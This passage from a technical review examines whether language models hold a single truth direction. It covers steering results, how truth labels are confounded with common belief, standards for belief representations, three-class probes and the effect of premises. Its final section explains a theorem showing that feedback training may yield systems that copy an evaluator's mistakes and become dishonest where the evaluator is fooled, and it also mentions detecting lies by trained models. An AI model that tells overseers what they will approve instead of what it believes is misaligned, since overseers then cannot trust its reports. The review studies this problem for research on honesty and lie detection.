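Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B have a cone of at least five dimensions that mediates truth judgments. But such a cone can exist even if a model's judgment depends on only a single direction *g*. Five perpendicular vectors can each be about 63 degrees from *g* (a cosine of 1/√5). Every combination of them with non-negative weights is then at most this far from *g*, so adding any of these combinations raises *L*. Removing a component can have a similar effect, because if activations for all statements lie far along a vector, removing that component is much like subtracting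 a constant.

The training objectives also don't distinguish truth from a preference for the word "Yes". The additions are meant to change the answer for false statements from "No" to "Yes", and the removals are meant to change the answer for true statements from "Yes" to "No". Yu and colleagues found similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, but "true" is also an affirmative word. Asking the model to answer "No" when a statement is true would better separate truth from a preference for affirmative words.

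They also present low cosines with the difference in means as evidence of additional structure. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Random directions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so values this small suggest that the training procedure forced the other vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means. If so, their low cosines are not a finding about the model.

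### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the general and domain-specific directions they had extracted by repeated projection. They used 1,024 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured how steering at layer 15 changed the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

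The average change was +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. These effects are small, raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 percent and lowering it by about 7 percent, respectively. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly. Steering had very little effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so the domain-specific directions strengthened knowledge the model was already using but did not correct its mistakes.

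Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The general direction may mix factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, which is irrelevant to SimpleQA. Or it may just combine specific directions, so that a probe can read it but the model does not use it as a unit. The first explanation has some direct support, because the direction specific to sycophancy reduced performance more than the general one.

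The negative result is weak evidence against a general truth direction that the model uses. Ying and colleagues' projection method finds readout vectors, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that these can be poor steering vectors even when the model uses the underlying feature. The task was also different. Marks and Tegmark changed the activation for one statement and asked the model to judge that statement, while Ying and colleagues added the same vector whether the answer was correct or wrong, so there was no obvious reason for a push towards "true" to favour the correct answer.

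### Which kinds of uniqueness interventions can settle

Interventions can put a bound on how many dimensions the model needs for a particular judgment, but they can't determine whether the truth subspace is unique, because that subspace is defined only by average activations. *The Confidence Manifold* uses distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace in which swapping the activation components of a correct and an incorrect answer reverses the model's prediction. In the five models tested, each at one layer, the best subspaces had one to five dimensions. When a subspace has two or more dimensions, its axes can still be rotated, so the method doesn't single out one direction.

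Steering alone cannot identify the truth direction. If steering along a candidate direction has no effect on the model's judgments, that is evidence against the candidate, but the "likely" direction shows that a direction that only correlates with truth can also affect them. Negated translations would be a harder test because the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones. Whether there is a unique best direction for reading truth from activations is a separate question, because the answer depends on the labelled activations and not on how the model uses them.

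Interventions are most useful for the fourth sense, whether the model itself uses one direction. A well-controlled effect shows that the model's output depends on the direction in that setting, but not that the model uses only that direction or that the direction represents truth. For one prompt, layer and pair of answers, the gradient *g* is unique in the model's own coordinates, and researchers can calculate it without searching for steering vectors. If *g* had nearly the same direction for cities, arithmetic and negated statements, and reversing the answer words so that "No" meant true changed little but its sign, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a single direction than the success of any one steering vector.

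## Which notion of truth the labels name

Even if researchers found a single direction that a model uses to judge statements on every subject, they would still have to establish what it represents. Nearly every truth probe learns from labels that people supplied, and those labels usually fit several properties at once, such as being true, being widely believed and being easy to check. Researchers cannot determine from the activations which of these properties the word "true" was meant to name.

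### Labels that agree on every item

If "true" and "commonly believed" give the same label to every training sentence, no probe trained on those sentences can tell them apart. Separating the two properties takes sentences on which they differ:

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | True and easy to check | A rater without references would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
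| Humans use only ten percent of their brains | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Switching doors wins the Monty Hall game, a well-known probability puzzle, two times in three | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| "This program has no errors", about a long program with one subtle bug | No | No | No | Probably |
| "The last woolly mammoth was female" or "The last woolly mammoth was male", whichever is true | Yes | No | No | No |

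Misconceptions are easy to label, so researchers can add them to a dataset. If common belief is wrong about 5 percent of the sentences and both labels are balanced, the correlation between common belief and truth is 0.9. A difference in means would then include 0.9 times the loading vector of common belief. Including common belief as a second label removes this bias, but the estimate of truth's loading vector from a thousand sentences is then only about as precise as one from 190 sentences in which truth and common belief are uncorrelated.

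The labeller's judgment is harder to separate from truth, because "true according to the labeller" matches the label on every sentence by construction. Researchers can separate truth from a less informed rater's verdict, for example by planting a bug that the rater will miss, but they can't do the same for their own best judgment.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's argument

The first section introduced Levinstein and Herrmann's objection that every training sentence needs an undisputed label. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, they point out that a probe is meant to read the model's view on questions that people can't answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" as examples of claims that can't go into a test set.

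Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a dataset's compilers share some popular misconceptions, a probe for common belief will match their labels better than a probe for truth will.

The argument works only if the model also represents the rival property. Otherwise it would count against every classifier trained on human labels, since the label "dog" on a photograph also agrees with "a person would call this a dog". Contrived rivals therefore matter little, but common belief is a serious rival because predicting what people write often requires tracking what they believe. The probe for the beliefs of a past era in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests that models do encode something like this. So accuracy on settled questions can't show that a probe tracks truth, though the argument doesn't establish that any particular probe tracks something else.

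A probe for the right property may still mismeasure the model's confidence, because the training loss applies to the probe's probabilities, not to the model. For example, the confidence loss in contrast-consistent search pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1, however confident the model is.

### Standards for a representation of belief

A lie detector has to find what a model takes to be true, which may differ from what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a model a representation of belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The last column considers how a direction for "most experts accept this" would do:

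| Standard | Requirement | A direction for expert acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its readings are mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer | Passes on any settled question |
| Coherence | Its readings are logically consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them | Passes except where experts accept neither a claim nor its negation |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Could pass |
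| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Could pass, especially in a model that imitates expert writing |

They suggest testing for use by changing the activation for a claim and observing whether the model acts less sensibly. For example, a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain might recommend a newspaper instead after an intervention pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood.

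Coherence is the most helpful standard for separating truth from expert acceptance, because researchers can test it on questions that nobody can answer. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the Milky Way has either an even or an odd number of stars. Degrees of belief in the two possibilities should add up to one, but a direction for expert acceptance should give both a low score. Coherence is too weak on its own, however, because whatever is true in some imaginary world is also coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann used contrast-consistent search to train linear probes on LLaMA-30B. On simple sentences and their negations, the probes had low losses, from 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was 53 to 56 percent.

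Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard, which doesn't strictly require a single truth direction. They would accept a more complicated method of reading beliefs if it worked across many subjects. For example, researchers might read beliefs about simple sentences at one layer and beliefs about compound sentences at a later one. On this view, the several directions described in earlier sections don't rule out a representation of belief, provided researchers can predict which one to read.

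Checking a belief detector also requires independent evidence of what the model believes, and this evidence may favour one kind of detector. In *Did you lie?*, a judge that read the trained models' written reasoning detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It scored this well partly because the method used to verify the models' beliefs favoured beliefs that the models wrote down.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

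Most probes force every statement into one of two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class, "neither", for claims a model has too little information about. They wrote these claims with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their datasets also contain true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and every class includes negated sentences.

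The study tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the probes, including a difference-in-means probe and Bürger and colleagues' classifier, were trained only on true and false statements. A calibration step let these probes output "neither" when the evidence didn't single out one label, but they still often confidently labeled invented claims true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. One of them also searched every token for the informative ones, which helped mainly when the test topic was new.

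Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to do the same for false statements. The effective rank of the two probes' directions measures how many dimensions they span, and it would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites. For the best method, it was 1.93.

This figure is compatible with a single truth axis. Suppose that true statements have average activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1.73), where the second coordinate represents only unfamiliarity. The three averages are then equally far apart. If the classes are the same size, the direction from the midpoint of the other two averages to the true one is at 120 degrees to the corresponding direction for false statements. Two vectors of equal length at that angle have an effective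 rank of 1.93 on the usual definition. The result may therefore arise because invented statements are in the "not true" class of one probe and the "not false" class of the other.

The labels also depend on whether a claim about something that doesn't exist counts as false. Bertrand Russell treated "The present King of France is bald" as false because there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. By Russell's account, the claim about Staakess is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead define "neither" relative to what a model has learned, so a true claim about an obscure village could also be "neither". Their labels can't reflect this because nobody knows which villages each model has learned about.

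Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter. They used the same three subjects and 16 models, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Their baseline probe separated true statements from everything else. They then moved one group of statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of the ordinary true statements in the test set received a different label:

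| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with invented names | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| All fictional claims | 1% | 1% | 8–9% |
| Fictional claims that are true in their story | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Random activations | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Datasets differ in how they label statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true, whereas the baseline of Dies and colleagues would label it not true. The choice appears to make little difference for cities and medicines, where relabelling fiction changed fewer predictions than relabelling random noise.

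Dies and colleagues attribute the larger effect of invented names to unfamiliarity, which they think exposes weaknesses in how models represent truth. A simpler explanation is that claims with invented names are much closer to true and false claims in activation space than fictional claims are. Fictional claims are far enough from both that a probe can classify them as true without moving its boundary between true and false claims. The 41 percent figure may also partly reflect the mix of data. The word dataset has 3,500 claims with invented names and only 2,469 true ones, so claims with invented names made up most of the "true" class after relabelling. The mix can't be the whole explanation, since the medical data have the smallest share of claims with invented names but more changed labels than the city data.

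Some sentences can't have a consistent label. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, asks how a probe should score "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true. The logician Alfred Tarski used similar reasoning to prove that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. A score of 0.5 suits "This sentence is not true", but no score suits a sentence which states that its own score is below 0.5. In a small test on Qwen3.5-4B, Jansma's probe labelled 94 percent of 36 ordinary sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to sentences of this kind. The argument proves that no probe can be right about every English sentence. Because it also applies to nonlinear probes and human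 judges, it isn't evidence against a direction that separates true from false statements about cities. Jansma agrees that truth probes can be useful.

### What a premise should change

The intended meaning of "true" also determines whether earlier text should affect a probe's score. Take the sentence "In New York, days are shortest in December", placed after the false claim that December is not in New York's winter. A probe for facts about the world should ignore the false claim, but a probe for what follows from the text should give the sentence a lower score. Schouten and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might measure:

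| Kind of belief | Text calls a relevant premise correct | Text calls the premise incorrect | Premise is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: ignores the text | No change | No change | No change |
| Conditional: takes the text at its word | Score moves as the premise implies | Score moves the other way or stays put | No change |
| Marginal: relies on the model's own view of the premise | Score may change | Same score as when the text calls it correct | No change |

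They tested these predictions on Llama 2 and OLMo models, using school science questions and descriptions of pictures that the models could not see. In Llama-2-7B, they trained a difference-in-means probe on science answers that followed relevant premises, and its scores were close to conditional belief. Answers that the premises supported averaged 0.86 when the text called the premises correct and 0.52 when it called them incorrect, while answers that the premises contradicted averaged 0.16 and 0.49.

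Training on answers without premises didn't produce a probe for prior belief. A logistic regression trained this way still scored supported answers 0.75 after premises called correct and 0.61 after premises called incorrect. An unrelated premise changed its scores about 85 percent as much as a relevant one, and a premise of random characters 89 percent as much. Training with premises reduced these percentages to 56 and 43 at the same layer. The percentages count changes in either direction, so random variation in the scores inflates them, but that variation also affects a user who relies on one score.

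Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to models. They would not expect a superficial correlate of truth to respond logically to premises, so their results also partly answer the worry about correlated properties. When they moved a premise's activations backwards along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, answers that the premise supports scored up to about ten percentage points lower, and answers that it contradicts scored higher. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it relates one statement to another. "True according to this text" could explain this result, though common belief could not easily do so.

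In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how much background text changes the truth direction itself, rather than how far a statement moves along a fixed direction. They told four newer models to support or refute each statement, with and without relevant background text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one to get a "truth vector". The vectors with and without background were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Background that contradicted what the models had learned turned the vectors further than background that agreed with it.

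However, the truth labels cancel out of these comparisons. For a true statement, the vector is the activation for supporting it minus the activation for refuting it, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Each statement has the same label with and without background, so changing the label reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The angles show how background affects a model's preparation to support or refute a claim, which is closer to agreement than to truth.

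### A theorem about training on feedback

People could also try to find out what a model believes by training it to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't observe. The problem of how to do this is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables affect one another, with special nodes for a system's decisions and rewards.

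In one of their examples, *Y* is whether a program is correct, *D* is the system's answer, and *E* is the verdict of an evaluator who can't always tell. The system receives a reward of 1 if *D* equals *E* and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if it equals *Y*, and honest if it is the value that the system considers most probable. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward in every set of circumstances under consideration. Friedl and colleagues prove two main results:

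- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can predict, every robustly capable system will repeat those mistakes, even when it believes otherwise.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one.

The second result follows because aiming for *Y* and aiming for *E* lead to the same answers whenever the evaluator is right. A system that aims for *E* is therefore optimal throughout training, and it becomes dishonest only when a program fools the evaluator.

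This result assumes that the training method is indifferent, meaning that as far as the developers know, it could produce any system that performs optimally in training. So the theorem shows only that honesty can't be guaranteed, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't give the probability that training produces a dishonest system, or cover methods that reliably favour honest systems over equally successful dishonest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem harder, since a system might have no concept that matches the question.

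The theorem covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so it doesn't show that truth probes must fail. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Rewarding a system changes its weights and may teach it to predict the evaluator, whereas a probe leaves them unchanged and can find only what the system's activations already encode. Researchers can also test a probe without labels by checking its coherence on unanswerable questions or intervening on the activations.

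The ambiguity in the labels carries over to probes. Suppose a model encodes both the truth and the evaluator's likely verdict, with perpendicular loading vectors, and the truth and the verdict agree on every training item. A difference-in-means probe then points along the sum of the two vectors. On a faulty program that the evaluator would approve, truth lowers the probe's score and the expected verdict raises it, so the probe gives the right answer only if truth has the longer vector.
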